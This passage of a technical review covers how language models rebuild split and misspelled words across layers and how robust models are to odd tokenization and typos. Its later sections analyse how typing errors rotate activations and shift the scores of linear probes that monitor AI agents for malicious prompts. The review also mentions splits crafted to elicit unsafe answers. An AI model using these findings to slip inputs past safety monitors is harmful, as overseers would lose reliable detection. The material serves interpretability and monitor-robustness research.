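The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the fourth stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

The idea came from an experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining the models, Lad and colleagues either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next, or swapped two neighboring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some neighboring layers hardly matters.

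The range of 72% to 95% evidently leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping that layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

Lad and colleagues then looked for separate evidence of each stage in up to 16 models from five families. Their evidence for detokenization is that early layers attend strongly to nearby tokens and that a head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the pieces of long words. They gave the model 16-token sequences, some ending in a four-token word such as "refurbishments". The word's last token attended most strongly to its first. This pattern was missing when the last four tokens did not form a word.

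The evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe that reads the hidden state of a word in two sentences and predicts whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe's accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The peak is only a little above 60%, and guessing would give 50%, so the test is a weak guide to where a model holds meaning. At the depth where accuracy peaks, the logit lens still gives a very uncertain prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues infer that the model has computed features of meaning but does not yet use them to predict.

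From about the model's midpoint, the logit lens predictions become steadily more certain. To find the neurons responsible, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and barely affect the others, while "suppression neurons" strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons first appear around the middle layers and become more common after that. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

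The norms of the feed-forward outputs also grow towards the end, so the last layers change the residual stream more. In a further test of the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues took a block of five layers and ran each layer twice. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made the final predictions more certain, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

Joshi et al. (2025) found a related effect in several open models answering multiple-choice exam questions. The upper layers adjust the model's confidence after its answer has settled. "Calibration" describes this better than "sharpening", because calibrating a model sometimes means lowering its confidence.

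### Why deleting layers reveals little about assembly

The damage from deleting the first layer can be explained more simply than by a dependence on detokenization. The later layers receive raw embeddings, which are unlike any inputs they received in training, and other ablations create the same kind of mismatch. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. If that description is right, deleting the layer can't show anything about how fragments combine.

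The ablations in Llama 2 7B support this reading, since zeroing the Layer 0 feed-forward output did harm at a point where the fragments had not yet combined. But "only the current token" is too strong as a general rule, because Kamoda and colleagues found first-layer heads in GPT-2 that match fragments.

The deletion test also averages over every token in a sample of ordinary text, and many of these tokens are complete words. Deleting a layer that is crucial only for split words might therefore hardly change the average.

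The results for the middle layers are also ambiguous, because the rest of the model may compensate for a removed layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, attributes up to 30% of this compensation to normalization. The share is larger when a head's output is replaced with zeros, the method Lad and colleagues used to remove layers.

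A small example shows how normalization can repair damage. Suppose the final vector is the sum of three contributions at right angles, each of length 1, and two of them each add 1 to the score of the correct token. Normalization divides by the length of the sum, √3, so the score is 2/√3, or about 1.15. Removing one of the two helpful contributions shortens the sum to √2, and the score becomes 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the divisor had stayed at √3, the score would have dropped to 0.58. The smaller divisor therefore offsets more than a fifth of the loss, even though no later layer has changed its output.

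Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between their stages approximate and add that several stages may take place in one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Split words are a clear example. Longer ones take more layers to assemble, so the model can still be combining the pieces of one word while it is already processing the meaning of another.

Describing the stages as percentages of a model's depth is also a problem. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) trained linear maps from the hidden states of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

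Word assembly doesn't seem to take more layers in deeper models. Busigin and Pinter found that Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, and Pythia 6.9B, which has 32, both reach the 80% mark for four-token words at Layer 6. That is 38% of the way through the smaller model and 19% through the larger one. A probe placed a quarter of the way through each model would read Pythia 1B at Layer 4, before this point, and Pythia 6.9B at Layer 8, after it.

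### Other accounts of what happens with depth

Lad and colleagues suggest that prediction starts around the middle of the model. But Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models make rough predictions from the first layer and then revise them. They applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 2 7B. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia make up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens in the first layer and about a third in the last. Around 80% of the early predictions from this group change by the last layer.

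These early "guesses" may come partly from the tuned lens itself, which is trained to match the model's final output. When a vector contains little information about the next token, the lens can best match that output by predicting common tokens. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by training a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token. That token still dominated the lens's predictions in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the guesses are an accident of the lens's training, but they might still mean only that early vectors contain little information about the next token, which Lad and colleagues would accept.

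They also found that the depth at which a prediction emerges depends on the token, which is more useful here. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first reaches the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20. When Pythia 6.9B answers a factual question with a three-token name, the first token emerges at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12. At any given layer, the model's next-token prediction may therefore be settled at some positions and far from settled at others.

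In one experiment that did not rely on a lens, they ran Pythia 6.9B on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and took the hidden state at the position where the model produces its answer. They then inserted that state at the same layer in a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. In late layers, the vector at the end of the prompt largely determines the kind of answer that follows, even if the rest of the prompt asks for something else.

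*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into three phases instead of four. In this account, roughly the first 20% of layers mix information between positions, the layers from there to about 85% of the way through compress it, and the rest refine the prediction. The first phase ends when the vector at the start-of-text marker suddenly becomes at least a thousand times longer. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on the marker, from which they copy almost nothing, so much less information moves between positions. The second phase ends after the other vectors catch up in length near the end of the model.

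In Pythia 410M, the marker's vector grows at about the same depth as the model assembles split words. The growth occurs at layer 5 whatever the input, and by Busigin and Pinter's measure, the model has most of the information for three-token words by layer 5 and for four-token words by layer 6. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward output at the marker in Llama 3 8B, the growth disappeared and the heads no longer concentrated their attention on the marker. Repeating this experiment with split words would show whether the last token then keeps attending to the earlier fragments into later layers.

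The word "compression" needs some care. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the vectors from all positions into one matrix and ask how much of their total squared length lies along a single direction. Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others align with the marker. They prove that the strongest direction accounts for at least

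(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total. If the marker's vector has length 1,000 and there are 100 others of length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 100, so this share is at least 99.99% even when α is zero. The matrix is highly compressed, but only because one vector is so long. The other 100 could be as varied as before. A probe that reads a word's last position does not read the marker, so this measurement cannot show that the word's own representation has become simpler.

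Their probing results are more relevant to monitors. Linear classifiers for sentiment, question answering and similar tasks worked best on layers between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where they did 10% to 20% better than on early and late layers. Next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept improving up to the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think compression makes the middle layers good for classification.

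Two later papers give reasons to doubt that compression is essential. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer follows the three phases, but that models modified to use gated attention show no clear compression phase. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that run the same group of layers several times. These models do not consistently compress their hidden states either, yet probes on them still tend to work best in the middle layers. Middle layers therefore seem to have this advantage in more models than compression can explain.

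Looped models also test whether the stages depend on total depth. In most of the models that Blayney and colleagues examined, attention goes through a whole cycle of stages in every loop, rather than once over the full computation. Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, has a cycle much like the Llama models'. Huginn-0125 does not resemble any ordinary model the researchers know of, probably because it normalizes the residual stream at every layer, which keeps any one vector from growing very long.

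In Ouro's later loops, the first few layers make the next token harder to read, and the remaining layers make it easier again. Blayney and colleagues call this repeated "detokenization". But they measured how well each layer predicts answers, not what happens to word fragments, so their result isn't evidence that Ouro reassembles words in each loop. In a model like this, the best place for a probe might be the middle of a loop rather than the middle of the whole computation.

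### A prediction about probes

These accounts differ, but in all of them the vector at a word's last position changes in roughly the same order. It first depends mainly on the word's fragments, then on the word's meaning in context, and finally on the token that comes next. If this order is right, we can use it to predict how probes at different depths should respond to a typing error.

A probe on the first layers would read features tied to spelling, so a typo would change its input a lot even if the meaning stayed the same. In the middle layers, if the model has reassembled the misspelled word, its vector should be similar to that of the correct word, and a probe for meaning should give nearly the same score. In the last layers, the model would use the vector to predict the next token, so a probe for meaning would find less information there, with or without a typo.

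This is a prediction, since neither Lad and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether changing a text's spelling changes a probe's score. The prediction could fail even if the stages are real. A middle-layer vector can hold traces of the spelling alongside the meaning, and a probe may learn to use those traces if they help on its training data.

The readout position matters too. In the middle of a prompt, the next token is the following word, which may have little to do with what a monitor is meant to detect. At the end of the prompt, the next token is the start of the model's reply, so a late layer could be a good choice there for detecting whether the model is about to comply with a request.

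A fair test would have to compare each probe's accuracy on misspelled text with its accuracy on correctly spelled text. Probes in the middle layers tend to be more accurate to begin with, so they could lose as much accuracy as the others and still score highest on misspelled text.

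## When reassembly fails: odd splits, misspellings and unfamiliar words

Llama 2 7B rebuilds most words from their fragments, but its success can depend on where the word is split. Busigin and Pinter demonstrate this with "advanced", which has its own token. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology" and the start of "manufacturing". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

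### What a bad split costs

To measure how much a split changes the predictions, Busigin and Pinter use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p(t) be the probability of the next token t after the intact word, and q(t) its probability after the split word. Then

KL = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when tokens that were likely after the intact word become very unlikely after the split word. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" gives 0.05. The table shows four more words, from a group chosen for the large gap between their best and worst splits.

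| Word | Best split | KL | Worst split | KL | Top prediction after the intact word | Top prediction after the worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.06 | show + n | 4.51 | in | ights |
| median | med + ian | 0.31 | media + n | 5.85 | household | ation |
| gender | g + ender | 0.05 | ge + nder | 3.85 | a comma | 8 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.27 | cr + ied | 4.26 | out | ie |

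A split that makes sense to a reader can still fail for the model. Reassembly fails when "shown" is split into "show" and "n", which separates the stem from the ending, but works when it is split into "sh" and "own". This may be because several of the failures end in a single letter, which could belong to thousands of words, whereas "vanced" can hardly follow anything but "ad". A handful of extreme examples isn't enough to establish that explanation.

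The same pattern holds across the whole pool of words. The share of matching top predictions falls from 78% in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity to 24% in the fifth with the lowest, and the KL divergence rises from 0.09 to 1.86.

The top prediction can change even when the model still identifies the word. After "g" plus "ender", a comma has a probability of 7.0% and a hyphen 6.6%, so a tiny shift could swap their order. The test also presents each word by itself. In a sentence about advanced technology, the earlier words might keep the model from treating the "d" as the start of "draft".

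### Predicting failure from an early layer

If the model assembles words early, the activations there should show whether assembly is going to succeed. Busigin and Pinter test this with their probe for successful splits. If μ_s is the average hidden state of the top fifth by canonicity and μ_f that of the bottom fifth, the probe's direction is

d = (μ_s − μ_f) / |μ_s − μ_f|

The score of a new hidden state h is the dot product h · d, so a state further towards the successful group scores higher. For Llama 2 7B, h is the hidden state after Layer 2.

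The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words, and 0.97 when trained and tested on split words inside Wikipedia sentences. When trained on isolated words and tested on new words in sentences, it still reaches 0.91. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.94 on isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

How much this transfer weakens in deeper layers depends on the model. In Pythia 6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT 6.7B the AUROC falls below 0.7, while in GPT-J 6B and Gemma 2 2B it stays above 0.8. A simple calculation shows how added context could cause the decline. Suppose that a sentence adds a vector c to the hidden state. The score then becomes

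(h + c) · d = h · d + c · d

If c · d varies more from sentence to sentence than h · d varies between good and bad splits, the scores mostly reflect the sentence. These layers can still contain information about the split along another direction, since a probe trained on sentences continues to find it there.

Because the probe works so early, Busigin and Pinter suggest using it to flag failures before the model has finished its answer, or to compare tokenizers. But they tested it only on words that have their own token, because words that the tokenizer normally splits have no single-token version to supply the training labels. A practical monitor would also have to judge the middle 60% of splits, which they left out of the test.

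The probe could also score well just by recognizing the last fragment, if splits that end in "n" or "d", for example, usually fail. The hidden state after Layer 2 still contains much of that fragment's own embedding. Cross-validation ensures that no word appears in both the training and test data, but the same final fragment can appear in both. This shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AUROC rises over the first layers, while the last fragment is there from the start. Testing the probe on pairs that share their last token, such as "po" plus "or" and "err" plus "or", would remove the shortcut.

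### Misspelled and unfamiliar words

A typing error is harder to repair than an artificial split because it changes the letters as well as the fragments. Kaplan and colleagues give "development" as an example. Swapping two letters produces "develpoment", which Llama 2 splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Adding an "f" produces "develfopment", which it splits into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", and "elf" is an unrelated English word.

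The table shows how often the hidden state at the last position matched the embedding of the correctly spelled word.

| Input to Llama 2 7B | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, artificially split | more than 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled | about 40% | 66% |

Recovery peaks at around layer 15 in both cases, so the model seems to handle misspelled words at about the same depth, but less successfully. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B do better.

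A vector that represented "development, but misspelled" might fail this strict test and still be useful to later layers. On the other hand, Kaplan and colleagues misspelled only words common enough to have their own token, and a rarer word would probably be harder to recover.

Llama 2 7B could never repeat 22.6% of naturally split words, even when they were spelled correctly. Llama 3 8B and Yi 6B recover more of these words. The experiment on typing errors did not include such unfamiliar words, so we don't know how often misspelling one stops a model from recovering it.

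### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Models might have dedicated components for repairing misspellings. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for them in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, for instance "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer, as in "a youneg swan".

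The misspelling also increases the number of tokens, so a neuron that responds to "youneg" may respond to any fragmented word. To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues prepared a third version with the correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one ("y" plus "oung"). If a_typo, a_clean and a_split are a neuron's average activations on the three versions, its score is

Δ = a_typo − max(a_clean, a_split)

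A neuron with averages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 scores only 0.1, because splitting the word activates it almost as much as misspelling it. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores count as "typo neurons".

Tsuji and colleagues also measured how unevenly each attention head spreads its attention over the available tokens, again comparing the three versions. The heads with the strongest responses mostly spread their attention more evenly when the text contains a typo. The researchers take this as a sign that these heads use the wider context instead of focusing on a particular token. They classify the 1.5% of heads whose attention changes most, in either direction, as "typo heads".

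### What happens without them

Setting the typo neurons' output to zero lowers accuracy on misspelled definitions in all ten models, but it also lowers accuracy on correctly spelled ones, as in these five models.

| Model | Misspelled, before | Misspelled, after | Correctly spelled, before | Correctly spelled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
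| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 80% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96% | 85% | 100% | 93% |

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons probably process grammar or word structure in general, as well as repairing typos. If they only repaired typos, accuracy on correctly spelled definitions would not fall, but in six of the ten models it falls by more points than accuracy on misspelled text. The opposite happens in only three models, all Qwen.

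Switching off the same number of random neurons changes accuracy by at most three points in every model except the smallest Llama. This shows that the typo neurons matter more than the average neuron, but neurons picked because they respond strongly to some input are likely to be more active than random ones anyway. A fairer comparison would use random neurons with similar activity levels.

The evidence for typo heads is weaker. In Gemma 2 27B, removing the typo heads lowers accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but removing the same number of random heads lowers it to 33%. In the Llama models, removing either group leaves accuracy at 18% or less, so comparing them is meaningless. The two smallest Qwen models do depend more on their typo heads than on random ones. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy is 41% without the typo heads and 88% without random heads. The researchers ran each experiment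 only once, and with so few heads removed, an unlucky random draw could change the result a lot.

### Early, middle and late layers

The typo neurons are in different layers in different model families. The two larger Gemma 2 models have the most in the first fifth of their layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth. All ten models also have many in the layers between.

Tsuji and colleagues interpret the early and late groups of neurons as using nearby tokens. They suggest that the early neurons help assemble the word, the late ones help turn it back into tokens or remove noise, and the middle group uses the wider context and does the main part of the repair. They base this division mainly on the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed for language models in general. Their own experiments located the neurons but did not separately test what those at each depth do.

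Comparing successes and failures gives more direct evidence. For each of the three Gemma models, Tsuji and colleagues identified typo neurons separately for 100 definitions that the model answered correctly despite the typo and 100 that it got wrong. In all three models, more typo neurons lie between 20% and 40% of the way through the model when the answer is correct. In the two larger models, more lie in the early layers when the answer is wrong.

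So a component that responds strongly to a typo can be disrupted by it rather than repairing it. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two cases. They found likely examples of both in Gemma 2 9B, using a definition of "unrefined" that contained a typo, "not refined or pbrocessed". A head in layer 5 seems to draw on words with related meanings, which could help restore "processed". A head in layer 2 normally tracks where sentences begin and end, and the typo appears to interfere with it.

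By contrast, *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that Llama models reconstruct words with scrambled letters mainly from the form of the word, with context playing a minimal role. Both results may be right, because scrambling keeps all of a word's letters, which may give the model more information than the fragments of "pbrocessed" do. The papers also studied different models and tasks, and neither tested the other's kind of error.

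### How whole models cope with odd splits

The evidence so far concerns single words. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much an unusual tokenization affects a model's performance on 20 benchmarks, including exam questions, trivia and arithmetic. It keeps the text the same and either splits the usual tokens further at random or feeds in each character separately. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) runs similar tests in 27 languages. The table shows the average share of performance each model lost.

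| Test | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

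Qwen 2.5 7B keeps more than 90% of its normal performance when it receives English text letter by letter, a format that would hardly ever have appeared in its training data. OLMo 2 7B does much worse. On a set of science questions, most with four options, its accuracy drops from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text is split into single characters. That is 42% of its normal score, but this percentage understates the loss because some answers are right by luck. If guessing gives 25%, only about a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing remains.

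Odd splits can even improve accuracy. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. The tokenizer normally groups digits from the left, so the same group can stand for thousands in one number and millions in another. Zheng and colleagues also cite other researchers who designed odd splits that cause models to produce unsafe answers.

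### What instruction tuning changes

The models in these tests had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Zheng and colleagues found that models without this training respond to character-level input with garbled text. One base model answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear".

But base models seem to recognize the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. They also showed both models a correctly spelled but oddly split word and a misspelled word, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

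Both models therefore process odd splits much like spelling mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model continues the text in the same style, including the mistakes, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written. Their training experiments support this. A small model stayed robust when they replaced the usual chat format with a plain question-and-answer template. But when they removed the markers between request and answer, the share of correctly spelled words in its output fell from 79% to 7%.

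### Other languages

Llama 3.1 8B loses about twice as much in the multilingual tests as in the English ones, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks and the methods of choosing splits differ. Within their own data, Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. The losses largely remained when they used only odd splits with about as many tokens as the usual ones, so longer inputs are not the main cause.

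The 27-language average excludes several of the languages with the most fragmented text, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters, which leaves hardly any room for odd splits.

Training on varied splits might help. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly varying the splits during training makes models substantially more robust. Ghosh and Jyothi tried an approach that takes less compute, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each repeated with up to 30 different splits. Accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, averaged over all languages. They call the method effective, but accuracy with normal tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. Fine-tuning on the same questions repeated 30 times with normal tokens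 raised accuracy on random splits to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from extra practice on the task.

### How whole models cope with typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of realistic typing errors in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They built a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages. It hits neighboring keys, swaps letters typed by different hands and makes more mistakes in longer words. It leaves numbers alone so that an error can't change the correct answer to a math problem. They tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with one, four and seven errors per ten words.

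Even at the lowest rate, most models lose some accuracy. On average, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model loses 9.9% of its score and the largest loses 3.7%. But larger models don't always lose less. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lose 5.7%, and the one in between loses 8.2%.

The effect of typos depends more on the task. At the lowest typo rate, Qwen judges whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as it does without typos. On school math problems, its accuracy falls from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. The effect also depends on the language. At one error per ten words, Qwen loses 17.5% in Bengali and 3.3% in French, while Gemma loses 11.9% in Russian but improves slightly in English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that typos in the single letters that make up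 Korean syllable blocks also consistently lower accuracy.

The kind of typo also affects the result. With four errors per ten words, Gemma 3 4B solves 42.7% of the math problems when the errors imitate real typing and 26.0% when they don't reflect the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains realistic typos. Experiments that insert random characters, such as those on typo neurons, may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary typos.

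In these tests, instruction tuning raises scores on clean text but does not make models more robust to typos. This seems to contradict the finding that robustness to odd splits comes from tuning, but the results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. Zheng and colleagues compared how fluently base and tuned models write, while Zhao and colleagues mostly scored whether an answer was correct. Tuning could stop a model from copying apparent mistakes into its answer without helping it understand a damaged word.

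### Why good answers can survive poor word recovery

Llama 2 7B fails to recover a third of misspelled words at any layer, yet many models lose only a few percent of their accuracy when the text contains typos. This is partly because few words go unrecovered. In a 100-word question with ten misspelled words, Llama 2 would fail to recover three or four, and the answer may not depend on any of them.

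Context can help the model work out what the damaged word was, or it can make the word unnecessary. The evidence for the first effect is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues found that artificially split words are only slightly harder to recover without the preceding text, and *Word Form Matters* also reports a small role for context. The second effect would fit the results of Zhao and colleagues, because a reader who misses a word can often still tell whether two sentences agree, while a math problem may depend on every detail.

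A low recovery score can also underestimate the model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that the two can correspond poorly when the input is given character by character, as in these results on a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Words or fragments recovered | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 2.3 |
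| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 35.8 |

Qwen has the lowest recovery score but also loses the least. The score counts a token only if some hidden state resembles its input embedding, so Qwen may represent many words in a form that the score misses. It may also need only some of the words.

Llama's result probably has to do with when it recovers words. The table gives the highest score at any layer, but Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens early on and most of the rest from the middle layers onward. To test which recovered words matter, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that points towards the recovered word's output embedding. Removing it from the early layers onward lowered accuracy sharply in all three models. Starting later, after most of Llama's words had become recoverable, made little difference, so words that the model recovers late seem to contribute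 little to its answer.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models recover more words early and are also more robust. On the same questions, the loss is 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. This relationship does not hold between families. Mistral 7B has a recovery pattern much like Qwen 2.5 7B's but loses 58.4 points, which leaves it at about the level of guessing.

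When writing an answer, the model can also go back to the fragments, because it can attend to every token in the question. Recovery tests look for a word only in single hidden states. This difference may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B can repeat more than 90% of oddly split words. A probe that reads one position at one layer can use only the information the model has already gathered there.

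## How typing errors shift what a probe reads

When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama 3.1 8B replies that the user probably meant "France" and answers "Paris". The typo changes the model's activations more than its answer. At the marker that ends the user's message, the angle between the activations for the misspelled and correctly spelled questions is 44°.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) give this example and measure how ordinary typing errors affect activations in general. They work at Zenity, which builds monitors for AI agents, including probes that detect malicious prompts.

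### How far one typo turns the vector

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced letters with their neighbors on the keyboard, at up to four places per prompt. They used only typos that kept the number of tokens the same, so the result would reflect a swapped token rather than a new way of splitting the word. They compared the hidden states at the altered token in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, at four depths in each model.

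On average, the typo rotates the vector by 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changes its length. The angle shows no systematic trend with depth, but it varies between prompts and typo positions, with a standard deviation of 10° to 24°.

The score of a linear probe is w · x + b, where w is the probe's direction and b is a constant. If a typo turns x into x′, the score changes by w · (x′ − x). When both vectors have length R and the angle between them is θ,

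|x′ − x|² = R² + R² − 2R² cos θ = 4R² sin²(θ/2)

so the distance between them is 2R sin(θ/2), the chord of a circle. The score can therefore change by at most

|w| × 2R sin(θ/2)

The chord is 0.73R for a rotation of 43° and 0.94R for one of 56°, so the change is nearly as long as the vector. If |w| is 1 and R is 10, a rotation of 50° could move the score by up to 8.5, but only if the vector moves exactly along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.13. The angle therefore gives only the maximum change in score, and finding the actual change requires testing the probe.

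*Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Zenity Labs' blog post about the paper, compares the rotation from one typo with the average angle between two unrelated prompts, which is smaller, at 34.6°. This comparison is misleading because the 34.6° comes from the end-of-message marker, which is the same token in every prompt, while the typo's angle is between two different tokens. A fairer baseline would be the angle between two different words in the same position.

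### The effect fades within about ten tokens

A typo can affect later tokens only through attention. In Llama, the rotation falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four depths, then declines slowly. Qwen and Gemma show the same drop at the deepest layer measured, although Qwen's curve has bumps in the middle layers.

The effects of two typos accumulate. When the typos are about two tokens apart, their combined effect on later tokens is around 1.6 times that of the first typo alone. When they are 15 or 25 tokens apart, the second typo has no effect before its own position, and after it the combined effect settles at 1.8 to 2 times that of one typo.

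A probe at the end of the message should therefore suffer most from errors in the last few tokens. These are the angles at the end marker in layer 31 of Llama:

| Difference between the two prompts | Distance from the marker | Angle at the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space after punctuation | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Question mark typed as a period | 1 token | 7.9° |
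| Question mark typed as a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
| Unrelated prompts | – | 34.6° |

The slash is a natural mistake, because on a US keyboard it appears when the typist forgets to hold Shift.

David and colleagues write in their discussion that ordinary typing variation rotates the activation at the *end of the message* by 43° to 56° in all three models. Their measurements contradict this. They found that range at the altered token, and none of the single edits in the table comes close to it at the end marker. Larger angles do occur at the end marker in short prompts, where four examples in the appendix, most with several errors, range from 31° to 46°.

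### How a rotated vector can still identify the word

A rotation of around 50° is compatible with the evidence that models often recover misspelled words, even if both findings describe the same vector. Suppose the vector for a correctly spelled word points exactly along a direction u. After a rotation of 50°, its component along u is cos 50°, or 64%, of its original length, and a component of 77% points in a new direction. A test that picks the best match among 32,000 words will still choose the right one, unless another word lies close to the new direction. But a monitor that raises an alarm only when the component along u exceeds 80% of the original length will miss the misspelled word.

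The new component could partly encode that the word is misspelled. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished prompts with typos from clean ones. Its average AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model, even for kinds of typo withheld from its training. Models could therefore represent both the error and the intended meaning.

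The experiments also used different typos. Most typos break a single-token word into several pieces, and David and colleagues excluded these typos from their measurements. Many of the remaining typos probably turn one word into another, as when "cat" becomes "car". The model then has no fragments to reassemble, and only the context can show that the user meant "cat". In a word of several tokens, the typo may also alter a token before the last one, where the model has not yet processed the whole word.

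Still, the lack of a trend with depth fits poorly with the idea that middle layers restore the correct word, which should bring the two vectors closer together in those layers. *TokDrift* (2025) reports a similar result for code. After some spacing changes that preserve the program's meaning, the hidden states remain dissimilar in the middle layers. The models are most sensitive to these particular changes, so the difference may reflect a real failure to recognize that the two versions are equivalent. To separate the explanations for ordinary typos, researchers could measure the rotation and try to recover the word from the same hidden state.

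### What three or so errors do to detection

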